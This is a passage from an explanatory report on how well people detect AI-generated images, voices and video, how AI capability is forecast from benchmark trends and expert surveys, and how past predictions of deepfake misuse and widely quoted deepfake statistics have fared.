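The effect was strongest for the most deceptive images. When people had identified a selected image as generated only 30% to 50% of the time, they identified its unselected versions 31 percentage points more often on average. For images they had identified more than 80% of the time, the difference was 4 points. A generator can therefore look far more deceptive in a study that uses carefully selected images than in one that uses unselected output.

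Both methods are valid, but they answer different questions. Unselected images show what automatic output would look like in bulk. In Kellogg Insight's *Are we any good at spotting AI fakes*, Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, uses the result for unselected images to argue that most AI images are not photorealistic. Selected images are closer to what a careful deceiver would post. Producing one doesn't take much patience. For 21 of the 39 prompts, the best of the new batch was at least as convincing as the image the researchers had picked, though a deceiver would still have to recognise which one it was.

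Viewing time matters too. After their first five images, Kamali's participants saw each further image for a randomly chosen time.

| Time on screen | Fakes called fake | Real images called real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 72% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 77% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | about the same |
| 20 seconds | 82% | about the same |

When people had 20 seconds to view each image instead of one, the share of generated images on which they did no better than guessing fell from 43% to 17%. Extra time helped most with images of objects that couldn't work as shown, such as a guitar with slack strings or a strap that merges into a jacket, because these flaws tend to be away from the main subject. It helped less with real photographs, perhaps because no single detail can prove that a picture is real.

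Pavão found the same pattern without controlling viewing time. People took 7.3 seconds per image on average, and quick answers were about as accurate as guesses. The people who took longer may also have been more careful, so Kamali's random assignment of viewing times is better evidence. Someone scrolling through a news feed spends less time on each picture than people did in either test, and hasn't been told to expect half of them to be fake.

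The studies appear to disagree about portraits, but both results fit the idea that people do better when a picture contains more familiar things to check. Roca and colleagues found that people were most accurate on human portraits and had more trouble with natural and urban landscapes. PetaPixel reports accuracy of 65% for portraits and 59% for landscapes. Kamali's participants did worst on portraits, catching 72.7% of generated ones, compared with 77.2% of full-length figures and 76.2% of posed groups. Kamali's comparison pictures all contained people too, with more hands, limbs and belongings for a generator to get wrong, while a landscape may contain none.

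The rise in accuracy with scene complexity that Kamali's paper reports is only approximate. People caught 73.4% of generated candid group scenes, the most complex type, which is barely more than the share of portraits they caught. The difference is clearer among the images that were hardest to identify. Of the generated portraits, 16% were in the hardest tenth of all the images, compared with 3% of posed groups.

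The age of the generator matters most for a trend and is the hardest factor to isolate. People caught 76% of the fakes in Kamali's test, which were made partly with Midjourney versions 5 and 6, and 52% of those that Pavão made with version 7. The 24-point gap may not be due to the newer version, because the two tests also pictured different subjects, selected images in different ways and recruited different people. Selection alone made a 31-point difference on Kamali's hardest images.

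Even within one test, newer technology isn't always more deceptive. PetaPixel reports that players of the Microsoft quiz misjudged images from GANs 55% of the time, compared with 37% for generated images in general. GANs are the older technology, but they are very good at plain, tightly framed faces. Measuring a trend in deception requires comparing old and new generators on the same kinds of picture, selected the same way and shown to the same pool of viewers. Comparing headline percentages from separate studies doesn't hold these conditions constant. *HYPE* made a controlled comparison of four GANs, and the larger experiment by Stein and colleagues made one of 41 generators.

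### People who do better than the average

Isabel Gauthier, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, objects to the message that nobody can tell the difference. She told SciTechDaily that "what you have is a distribution of people", some of whom do very well. With Jason Chow and Rankin McGugin, she developed the AI Face Test to measure how much people differ in this ability. People who scored well tended to score well again when retested later, which would not happen if they had just been lucky.

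Kamali's results support her claim less strongly than they seem to. Of the 15,205 participants who judged at least ten images, 34% got nine or ten of their first ten right. Only 1% would do so by tossing a coin, but that is the wrong comparison. If everyone had the same 75% chance of being right on each image, about 24% would do so. If that chance were 79% for the people who stayed for ten images, luck alone would produce the whole 34%.

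Pavão's scores are better evidence that some people are better at this than others, even though the average was only 54%. Scores per 20-image round had a standard deviation of 14 points, whereas luck alone would produce 11 if everyone had the same 54% chance on every image. The excess implies that underlying ability had a standard deviation of about 8 or 9 points. Someone one standard deviation above average would therefore get roughly 62% right in the long run and still misjudge nearly four images in ten.

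*Super-recognisers*, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, also do better. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues compared 36 of them with 89 motivated volunteers and a more typical sample. The super-recognisers beat the typical sample by 15% and the volunteers by 7%. The volunteers were therefore about 8% ahead of the typical sample, so whatever set them apart mattered about as much as exceptional face recognition. The paper's title suggests the super-recognisers had noticed that synthetic faces are more average than real ones.

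ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* reports that people with ordinary ability did only slightly better than chance at telling AI faces from real ones after researchers screened out images with obvious flaws, but thought they were good at it. UNSW's article of the same title (2026) warns that this overconfidence could make people easier targets for fraud.

The two research groups disagree about which ability matters. Gauthier's team found that neither face recognition, intelligence nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted scores on the AI Face Test. The best predictor was a general skill at telling similar objects apart, which Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* (2026) presents as the main finding. Super-recognisers may be unusual in other ways, such as having taken many visual tests. Face recognition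 may also help only at the extreme top of the range, which includes hardly anyone in an ordinary sample.

### Whether training helps

Training can raise the share of fakes that people catch without making them better at telling fakes from real photographs. Suppose people catch 50% of fakes and distrust 30% of real photographs. After a lecture on the dangers of AI, they catch 60% and distrust 40%. They have become more suspicious, but their overall accuracy is still 60% and d′ hasn't improved. A useful study therefore has to report both the share of fakes caught and the share of real photographs distrusted.

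Some training makes people better at recognizing both generated and real images. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, participants correctly identified 42.1% of generated images before seeing a few examples and 55.9% afterward. Their accuracy on real images also rose, from 77.5% to 81.9%. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished the two, nearly doubled from 0.56 to 1.06.

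*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested training on 32 analysts, whose job involves judging evidence. Each analyst judged 40 images before the training and 40 after it. In the 30-minute session, an expert explained typical flaws in generated images, using 50 generated and seven real examples. The test images came from Kamali's collection, and the researchers matched real and generated ones by subject so that analysts couldn't succeed by learning which scenes tended to be fake.

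*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* found that analysts' accuracy rose by 9 points after training. Accuracy on real photographs rose by 14.2 points, which implies a gain of about 4 points on fakes, so the analysts mainly got better at not mistaking real photographs for fakes. Some of the improvement could also come from practice, because comparing the same people before and after training can't separate the effects of the two.

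Fewer false alarms matter more in daily life than in a test, because most pictures people see are real. Suppose 100 out of every 10,000 images are generated, and a viewer catches fakes and wrongly suspects real photographs at the same rates as Kamali's participants. The viewer catches 76 of the fakes and wrongly suspects 2,574 real photographs, so 97% of the suspicions are wrong. Lowering the false alarm rate by 14 percentage points would remove about 1,400 of these mistakes. Wrong suspicions also do harm. Kamali and colleagues mention a politician who publicly claimed that a genuine photograph of an opponent was AI-generated.

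Other studies found little or no improvement. *Is it AI?*, Ederer's student thesis with 192 participants, found that training left overall accuracy unchanged. Pavão's participants hardly improved with repeated attempts, scoring 53.3% in first rounds and 53.8% over all rounds. The benefits of training on rendering flaws may also not last, because the analysts practised on the weaknesses of 2024 generators, which developers have good reason to remove. Someone who learned in 2023 to count fingers may now be more confident that a fake is real if it has the right number.

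### Cloned voices and video

Generated voices have followed a similar course to generated faces, but later. According to a research summary by Kamali and colleagues, listeners in 2020 still rated synthetic speech below human speech for quality and clarity. By 2024, participants in an experiment by Barrington and Farid couldn't tell 20-second recordings of generated voices from authentic ones. That is long enough for a short phone message, but a longer conversation would give a listener more chances to notice something odd and would require the software to respond convincingly.

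Moving faces have been harder to fake. Groh and colleagues found in 2022 that people identify deepfake videos much more often than chance, and suggested that people have a specialised ability to process how faces change over time. But Shen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which deepfake videos of graded difficulty confused most viewers. In those videos, software had placed one person's face on another's body. Newer models generate the whole clip, so there is no seam between two blended sources. The results from 2022 and earlier may therefore be a poor guide to what viewers can spot in 2026.

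Viewers also use different evidence for video. In a 2024 experiment, they judged political speeches partly by whether the politician spoke in a familiar way. This helps them detect a fake with a clumsy script, but not one whose script copies the politician's style. In another study, viewers noticed visual faults in deepfakes but rarely connected them with manipulation. People are more likely to make that connection when they are looking for fakes, as in a discrimination test.

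Frank and colleagues (2023) tested whether people in several countries could tell generated images, audio and text from real ones. Pavão groups the study with others in which people did slightly better than guessing, while *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes what appears to be the same study as finding that people were often at or below chance. Either way, by 2023 people were not reliably better with audio or text than with images.

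Skill at detecting generated media of one kind may not carry over to another. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* tested for a general ability to tell real from generated across faces and voices, and did not find one. A bank that chooses fraud staff for their ability to spot generated faces can't assume they will notice a cloned voice on the phone.

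## Forecasting capability from benchmark trends

Forecasters make predictions from benchmark results in four main ways. They extend a curve of past scores, relate scores to computing power, track the falling cost of reaching a fixed score, or look at how long earlier benchmarks lasted. Each method needs at least one assumption that can't be derived from the scores. The target dates of several forecasts have now passed, including some about images and video.

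### Fitting a curve to past scores

In this method, the forecaster picks a type of curve, fits it to past scores and their dates, and extends it to predict the score on a future date.

Suppose someone in early 2016 had done this with the winning ImageNet entries of 2012 to 2015, whose top-5 error fell from 16.42% to 3.57%.

| Curve fitted to 2012–2015 | Error in 2016 | Error in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
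| Straight line in the error rate | −1.3% | −5.7% |
| Straight line in the logarithm of the error | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100% accuracy | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Actual winner | 2.99% | 2.25% |

The straight line predicts a negative error rate, which is impossible. The other two curves predict positive rates, but the 2017 winner made roughly 1.7 times as many errors as they predicted.

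An S-curve starts slowly, steepens, and flattens towards a ceiling:

score = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here t is the date, L is the ceiling, k is the steepness and m is the date at which the score is halfway to the ceiling. Early scores provide very little information about L. Suppose a new benchmark's best scores in three successive years are about 5%, 10% and 17%. A curve with a ceiling of 100% and one with a ceiling of 50% can both fit all three scores to within half a percentage point. Three years after the last of these scores, the first curve is at 63% and the second is at 43%.

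Forecasts based on smooth curves also miss sudden jumps in capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of language models, which improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

### Scaling laws

A *scaling law* relates a model's error to compute, the number of calculations its developers used to train it:

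error = floor + a × compute^(−b)

The floor is the error that no amount of compute removes, a sets the size of the remaining error, and b sets how quickly that remaining error shrinks as compute increases. The forecaster fits these numbers to results from models trained with different amounts of compute, then uses them to predict the error for a larger amount. To predict when models will reach that error, the forecaster also has to predict how much compute developers will use.

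Suppose the floor is 2%, the current error is 10% and b is 0.3. More compute can remove at most 8 of the 10 points. Ten times the compute multiplies those 8 points by 10^(−0.3), or about 0.5, which reduces them to about 4 and leaves a total error of about 6%. A hundred times the compute leaves a total error of about 4%.

A forecaster who has seen only the first two results, 10% and 6%, has to guess the floor, and each guess implies a different value of b.

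| Assumed floor | b | Error with 100 times the compute | Error with 10,000 times | Compute needed for 3% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.22 | 3.6% | 1.3% | About 230 times |
| 2% | 0.30 | 4.0% | 2.5% | About 1,000 times |
| 4% | 0.48 | 4.7% | 4.1% | Impossible |

All three curves fit the two results exactly. They still predict roughly the same error at a hundred times the compute, but they differ on whether a 3% error is possible at all. Only results close to the floor would show whether it is, and a forecaster doesn't have those yet.

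The error floor on ImageNet partly reflects wrong labels. Correcting the labels would move the floor, so a floor fitted to the original labels isn't a limit on machine vision.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a model based on scaling laws to ImageNet results and divided the progress between compute, data and better algorithms. These factors interact, so the credit each one gets depends on the order in which they are added. The researchers therefore used *Shapley values*, which average a factor's contribution over every possible order. Better algorithms contributed about as much as more compute. Most of the algorithmic improvements reduced the compute needed for a given accuracy, rather than the data. The researchers estimate that the compute needed halves every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

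That interval makes forecasts very uncertain. In the example above, suppose developers hold compute constant while algorithms improve for three years. If the compute needed to reach a given error halves every nine months, the improvement is equivalent to using 16 times the compute and lowers the error from 10% to 5.5%. With halving every 25 months, the error would be 7.9%, and with halving every four months, 3.2%. The example treats the floor and b as known, so a real forecast would be even less certain.

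### The falling cost of a fixed score

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that training a network to a fixed level of accuracy on ImageNet, that of AlexNet, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. Efficiency had therefore doubled about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer hardware, would have made compute 11 times cheaper. Together, the two gains would make the same result nearly 500 times cheaper.

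Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a halving time of nine months, which would imply about 650 times less compute over seven years. The slow end of their interval implies only about 10 times less, so their estimate doesn't contradict Hernandez and Brown's. The two studies also measure different things. Hernandez and Brown compared networks at a single accuracy level, which was modest even by 2014, and efficiency at today's best scores may improve at a different rate.

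Efficiency trends predict the cost of matching performance that models have already achieved, but not the next record score. Suppose a training run costs $1 million today and hardware efficiency doubles every two years. In four years, the same result would cost about $31,000 at Hernandez and Brown's rate and about $6,200 at the nine-month rate. Costs can keep falling for years after the top score has stopped rising.

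### How long benchmarks last

A forecaster can also use the launch and saturation dates of past benchmarks to estimate how long a new one will stay useful, but the estimate depends on what counts as saturation. ImageNet's challenge ran for six years before only 40 images separated the top two entries. On MMMU, models overtook the best student in a little over two years, and GenEval scores rose from 0.61 to about 0.90 in under three. These periods end at different events (a near tie between the leaders, models passing people, and scores nearing the maximum), so they do not show that image benchmarks now saturate faster.

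Akhtar and colleagues avoided this problem in 2026 by applying a single definition to all 60 of their text benchmarks. They also recorded how each test was built, which languages it covered and how accessible it was, to see which features were associated with saturation. But they measured saturation at only one point in time, so their finding that nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated doesn't show how long a benchmark takes to saturate.

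Counting only the benchmarks that have already saturated makes benchmark lifetimes look too short. Suppose researchers launched five tests four years ago. Three saturated after one, two and three years, and two are still useful. The median lifetime is two years for the saturated tests but three years for all five.

Designers also choose how hard a test is at launch. Hu and colleagues discarded GenOlympiad prompts that current models handled well, which should make their test last longer even though the models are the same. Predicting how long a benchmark will last therefore partly means predicting what its designers will do. Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation isn't always bad, because on a valid test it can mean that the task is solved.

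### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley paid for forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks as of each June from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters made their predictions on Hypermind, a prediction platform, with a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent for June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Error of the forecast |
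|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7 | 50.3 | 37.6 too low |
| MMLU (school and professional exams) | 57.1 | 67.5 | 10.4 too low |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0 | 75.3 | 2.3 too low |
| CIFAR-10 with adversarial images | 70.4 | 66.6 | 3.8 too high |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, while both vision results fell inside. Vision may have been more predictable by then, but a test on which systems already score around 70% leaves no room for a result 38 points above the forecast. Forecasters overestimated progress only on the benchmark that measures resistance to deliberately altered images.

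The MATH error was large partly because of timing. The 50.3% result appeared on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the record was about 7%, and the forecast would have been nearly 6 points too high.

Steinhardt then registered forecasts of his own. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), which covers only MATH and MMLU, he reports that the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his predictions, both near the middle. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. In a separate tournament, generalist forecasters with strong track records had at first put only a 5% chance on the best MATH score passing 55% by 2024, but it did so a year early.

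Steinhardt judged that AI experts had forecast better than those generalists. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the same tournament on 38 questions about AI and other risks, all resolved by mid-2025, and found the two groups similarly accurate overall.

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed a larger set of 69 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Forecasters had again underestimated progress on benchmarks, but they had overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. Some of the biggest misses were on image and text benchmarks. About 70% of the predictions beat a forecast that treated every outcome in the range as equally likely, which is a low bar.

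AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the combined forecasts in a survey about 2025 were "about right on benchmarks", though too low on revenue growth. Adding a few points to every forecast to correct for past underestimates would therefore be a mistake.

### The bet on image prompts

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader $100 that by June 2025 image generators would learn to combine objects and details as instructed. At the time, generators asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. The reader, Vitor, thought that a real solution would need something close to human-level AI.

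They agreed on five prompts, including the fox, a llama with a bell on its tail, and a stained glass picture of a woman with a raven that has a key in its mouth. A model would make ten images for each. Alexander would win if at least three prompts each had at least one image that was correct in every detail.

| Date | System | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to Surge AI |
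| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 according to Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander, 4 according to another user |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 |

The September 2022 dispute began with Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI had its staff check the pictures. The staff accepted the cat in a top hat, but thought the llama's bell looked more like a globe and the red basketball looked orange. Scott Alexander withdrew his claim to have won. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that he later won, which the agreed judge, the writer Gwern, confirmed.

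The December 2024 scores differ for similar reasons. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* used four images per prompt instead of ten and failed only the raven picture. In assessing a December 2024 claim about Imagen 3, Alexander also failed the fox picture because he thought the fox still had no lipstick.

Alexander won the bet, but he had also written that he expected such problems to disappear within "a few months" of research, and by his own later count it took about two and a half years. Other forecasters were too early as well. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a 90% community forecast, from 85 people, that a model would pass in 2023, but none did. Alexander mentions that prediction markets gave 62% for the same question.

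The ten attempts made the test easier than it sounds. If a model gets a prompt right with probability q each time, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − q)^10

For q = 20%, that is 89%. A model that was wrong four times out of five on every prompt would therefore meet the bet's terms about 99% of the time. ChatGPT 4o far exceeded those terms by getting all five prompts right on the first try.

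In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won on the agreed terms but disputes that AI has mastered *compositionality*, the ability to build a whole from its parts. Alexander's own post shows ChatGPT 4o failing to correctly draw a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a set headline, and a raven holding a key. The low GenOlympiad scores of October 2026 also support Marcus on the broader claim. Surge AI had raised the same doubt after its January 2024 check, noting that the five prompts weren't very detailed. The bet did establish that, within three years, models could handle two or three linked details.

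### Image and video milestones in expert surveys

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when various tasks would become feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do them within a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023) checked 32 of these predictions in February 2023, counting a task as done only if someone had achieved it publicly. Because a feasible task might still take a year to achieve, Levermore scored the forecasts at 5.5 years after the survey.

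Three of the tasks involved images or video. The first three columns of figures give respondents' median estimates of how many years after 2016 the chance of success would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Task | 10% | 50% | 90% | By February 2023 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2 | 4.5 | 6.5 | Done | 0.25 |
| Label images after a single example | 4.5 | 8 | 20 | Not done | 0.01 |
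| Generate a video from a photograph | 5 | 10 | 20 | Done | 0.81 |

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Levermore rounded each probability down to the nearest one given, so the video forecast counts as 10% and its score is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. Video was the clear miss, since the median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by 2026 and it arrived more than three years sooner.

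Levermore estimates that the researchers expected about nine successes across all 32 tasks, and counts ten. Their average Brier score was 0.21, which Levermore considers fairly good. It would have been about 0.27 if every predicted date had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if every one had been 1.5 times sooner. However, someone who gave every task the same 28% chance (nine in 32) would have scored 0.22. The researchers judged the overall pace well, but these scores are weak evidence that they knew which tasks AI would achieve first. The rounding counts against them, and Levermore's verdicts involve some judgement.

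The surveys' best-known question is when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. It is too early to check the answers, but they have changed considerably. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2042 in the one taken in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023. Respondents in the latest survey gave 2098 for when all occupations could be automated. The 56-year gap between answers to such similar questions is a good reason not to rely on either date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this sensitivity to wording among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the chance that optimists about AI are more likely to work in the field.

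### Whether progress in vision predicted wider progress

People who saw rising ImageNet scores as a sign of future AI progress usually argued that the methods were general and would carry over to other tasks. The opposing argument, which the 2018 report itself includes as a caveat, is that researchers tend to choose tractable tasks.

Much of what followed fits the argument from generality. Language models improved faster on mathematics and exams than forecasters expected. Levermore judged that by early 2023 systems had met all three of the survey's question-answering milestones, as well as the one for writing Python code. Efficiency also improved outside vision. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes earlier work by Dorner on systems that learn by trial and error, which came to need orders of magnitude less practice to reach a fixed level in games and simulated physics.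 Alexander goes further and argues that whenever critics name something AI can't do without "real understanding", better pattern-matching eventually does it. His examples are striking, but he picked them after the fact.

Levermore's list is fairer because AI Impacts fixed it in 2016, before anyone knew which tasks AI would achieve. The results give the selection argument some support. None of the three physical tasks (folding laundry, running a 5-kilometre race, and assembling LEGO) had been achieved by February 2023, although respondents had given laundry a 50% chance of being achieved within 5.5 years. Levermore also found slower progress than expected in game playing. Prieto's contrast between fast progress on benchmarks and slower growth elsewhere also supports the argument, but it is weaker than it looks. As Prieto notes, many of the supercomputers in the computing-power questions run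 simulations and have little to do with AI, and counts of new papers may follow conference deadlines.

The two arguments lead to the same prediction for tasks with plenty of digital examples and an easy way to mark the answers, so success on MATH and MMLU isn't evidence for one over the other. Their predictions differ for tasks without those advantages, where the selection argument was more accurate up to early 2023. But three physical tasks are a small sample, and robots depend on hardware as well as learning methods. ImageNet's curve was a reasonable hint in 2018 that text and code might improve quickly too, but nobody could have used it to predict that the highest score on MATH would jump from 7% to 50% in a single day.

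## Forecasting misuse from capability trends

A rising benchmark score can show that image generators are improving. A forecaster who uses it to predict more fraud or propaganda also has to estimate who will misuse the generators, how often, and how successfully. Researchers have made such predictions since at least 2018, and the deadlines for several have passed.

### The steps from capability to harm

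A misuse forecast has to answer five questions.

| Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| What can the system make? | Image benchmarks |
| What does it cost, and who can use it? | Prices, free software, efficiency trends |
| How many people try to misuse it? | Police and platform records, knowledge of motives |
| How many people does it deceive? | Discrimination tests, in part |
| How much harm follows? | Financial losses, victims' reports |

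FID, prompt tests and arenas indicate only what the system can make. Discrimination tests give a rough idea of how many people a fake would deceive, but their participants expect fakes and have little besides the image to judge by, whereas the target of a scam doesn't expect a fake and may know the person in the picture. No image test shows how many people will try to misuse the system.

A simple model of the later steps is

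number deceived = attempts × viewers per attempt × share of viewers deceived

Suppose the share of generated images that viewers recognise as generated falls from 71% to 54%. The share they miss then rises from 29% to 46%, a factor of 1.6. This factor can't rise much further, because viewers who guessed at random would miss 50%, a factor of 1.7. But cheaper software could increase the number of images a hundredfold. If each image has one viewer, the number of people deceived would rise from 290 with 1,000 images to 46,000 with 100,000. Nearly all of that increase comes from the number of images, which accuracy tests don't measure.

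But people won't have a hundred times as much time to look at pictures. If they see only twice as many generated images as before, the number of deceptions rises about threefold instead of 159-fold.

Better fakes may also help private fraud more than public propaganda. If a fake has to fool three employees who judge it independently, greater realism raises its chance of success from 2.4% to 9.7%. With a public video, a single viewer who notices can warn the rest, and even at the higher miss rate, the chance that ten independent viewers all miss the fake is about 1 in 2,400. However, a warning doesn't always reach the people who believed the video.

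Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, examine what turns a capability into repeated attempts at misuse. Malicious users have to know about a technique and believe it will help them. They need the skill to use it, or a product that makes skill unnecessary, and the technique has to fit into what they already do. They will keep using it only if it benefits them or they think it does.

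Their examples show how much these conditions vary. Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expression in a video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product. Generated faces took over a year to reach websites that anyone could use, but were then useful immediately because people who create fake accounts already needed profile pictures. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this progression an *access ratchet* because wide access is hard to reverse. A technique that nobody has misused yet could be one step from widespread misuse or several, so the lack of misuse so far is only weakly reassuring.

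Capability and access don't guarantee an attempt either. Intelligence officials told journalists that China and Iran had made deepfakes for the 2020 US election but never released them, according to Steptoe's *AI Tech Evolution Poses Rising Business and Political Risks*. If this second-hand account is right, a forecast based on what those governments could make would have been wrong.

### Predictions since 2018

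Brundage and colleagues presented their scenarios as illustrations, not definitive forecasts, and warned that some might not happen even if they became technically possible. They still stated some fairly specific expectations about impersonation, propaganda and surveillance.

According to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), there was no obvious reason why synthetic voices could not become indistinguishable from real recordings. The report's forecasts covered the five years to early 2023. This one was about right, since by 2024 listeners in an experiment could not tell short cloned recordings from real ones.

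They expected propaganda to include realistic videos of state leaders and messages tailored to individual voters. They also thought that convincing forgeries would make it easier for people to deny genuine evidence. This happened quickly, and by 2019 Ovadya and Whittlestone could cite claims of fakery that had helped to justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a cabinet minister in Malaysia. People can make such claims without generating any video, as long as the public knows that a fake could exist.

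They argued that governments could already collect surveillance data on most citizens, but that many authoritarian ones couldn't afford to make full use of it. Software that picks out the important clips would let a few officials monitor many more people. Accuracy benchmarks may be a poor guide to when this happens, because a government that doesn't mind detaining the wrong person can use a system with an error rate that a court would reject.

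Brundage and colleagues also expected attempts at misuse to increase along with the general use of AI, as had happened with electricity and computer networks. This is plausible, but they gave no rate or date, so almost any outcome would fit the prediction.

In June 2018, Rebecca Crootof, one of the report's authors, made a testable bet that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world before the end of the year. According to Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (2018), which quotes Wired, the video had to get more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it, and the prize was a Manhattan cocktail. In a 2018 article on the website beSpacific, digital forensics expert Hany Farid similarly predicted that such videos would start to appear in that year's US midterms and the 2020 election.

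Crootof seems to have lost the bet. InformationWeek's headline about the midterms was *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election*, and a later Valley News article reports that AI-generated videos had yet to cause a political scandal in the US. Both concern only the United States, while the bet covered every country, so they don't quite settle it.

Cruder methods did cause trouble. In 2018, the year of the midterms, someone sped up a clip of the journalist Jim Acosta to make his arm movements look more aggressive. In 2019, a video distorted to make Nancy Pelosi's speech sound slurred passed 3 million views. That is more than the bet required, though the total may include views after people had exposed the edit.

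Hwang (2020), in *Deepfakes*, a paper for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, made a more cautious forecast in which these cheap alternatives were central. The paper examined why propagandists had made so little use of deepfakes. The best ones could require eight processors costing a few thousand dollars each, as well as expertise and plenty of footage of the target, while a misleading caption on an old photograph cost almost nothing.

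Hwang expected costs to fall as developers built the technology into simple apps. He also thought popular apps would make their own fakes easier to detect, because every fake they produced would be another example for training detectors. He therefore considered a few custom-made fakes from well-funded campaigns a greater threat than many amateur ones. In an assessment for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Hwang reached the same conclusion but added that even sophisticated groups would be limited by the need to avoid being identified, find enough data and allow time to train a model.

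Hwang was right about the resources needed to make deepfakes, but these have fallen so far that some of the limits he described now matter less. CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon* describes considerable reductions in the data, computing power and money needed for realistic fakes. Hwang also expected deepfakes to depend on human scriptwriters for the foreseeable future, but language models can now write a passable script.

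In a study of ten financial scenarios for the Carnegie Endowment, Bateman separated harm to victims from harm to the financial system. He concluded that deepfakes could hurt individual people, companies and regulators, but did not seriously threaten the stability of global finance or of markets in healthy economies. Emerging markets and countries already in a financial crisis were more exposed. An increase in fraud would be consistent with this forecast. It would also confirm a forecast of "more harm", but that forecast doesn't specify how serious the harm would be.

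Other forecasters relied more directly on technical trends. In 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, who also co-wrote the 2018 report, inferred from the rate of AI progress that deepfakes would become "better, cheaper, and easier to make", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Harmful application of deepfakes growing rapidly online, new report warns*. His forecast, which covered only capability and cost, was correct.

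Preparation can reduce the number of people a fake deceives even as fakes get better. When a fake video of Ukraine's President Zelenskyy appeared during the war, his office, which had already warned the public about deepfakes, disowned it immediately. Brookings (2023) cited this example but argued that the challenge to online information would "only grow" as AI improved and computing became cheaper, which doesn't automatically follow.

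### Where two popular numbers came from

People often support claims about the volume of fakes with one of two figures, "8 million deepfakes in 2025" and "90% of online content".

The UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* gives an estimate of eight million deepfakes shared in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. A UK government case study states the eight million figure as fact, while the IET's *UK government to crack down on deepfakes with world first detection framework* calls it "projected". Colman, who heads a company that sells deepfake detection, also calls it "projected" in *1,500% Surge in Deepfakes* and credits a UK government study. Miyachi (2026), in *Deepfakes Year in Review*, instead credits the cybersecurity firm DeepStrike.

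The figure of 8 million looks more like an extrapolation than a count, because 500,000 doubling every six months for two years gives exactly 8 million. It is also unclear whether a video that a thousand people repost counts once or a thousand times.

Miyachi repeats these figures with a further mistake, giving nearly 1,500% as the annual growth rate. An increase from 500,000 deepfakes to 8 million is 1,500% over two years, or about 300% a year. Growth of 1,500% a year would have produced 128 million deepfakes by 2025.

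The source of the 90% figure is clearer. A report by the European police agency Europol stated that, according to experts, "as much as 90 percent" of online content may be synthetic by 2026. Harrison, in *Experts*, quoted the sentence accurately, but under a headline that changed "may be" to "will be". ZINE's *Sourcing Truth* describes how its writers repeated the claim and, after a reader challenged it, traced it through the website Futurism to Europol's Innovation Lab. Europol's sentence doesn't identify the experts or give a method for measuring "online content".

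Europol's 90% figure covered all synthetic media, which it defined to include anything that AI had generated or altered, so a holiday photograph brightened by a phone could count. Europol added that most synthetic media served purposes such as gaming and better services, so the figure was not a forecast of misuse either.

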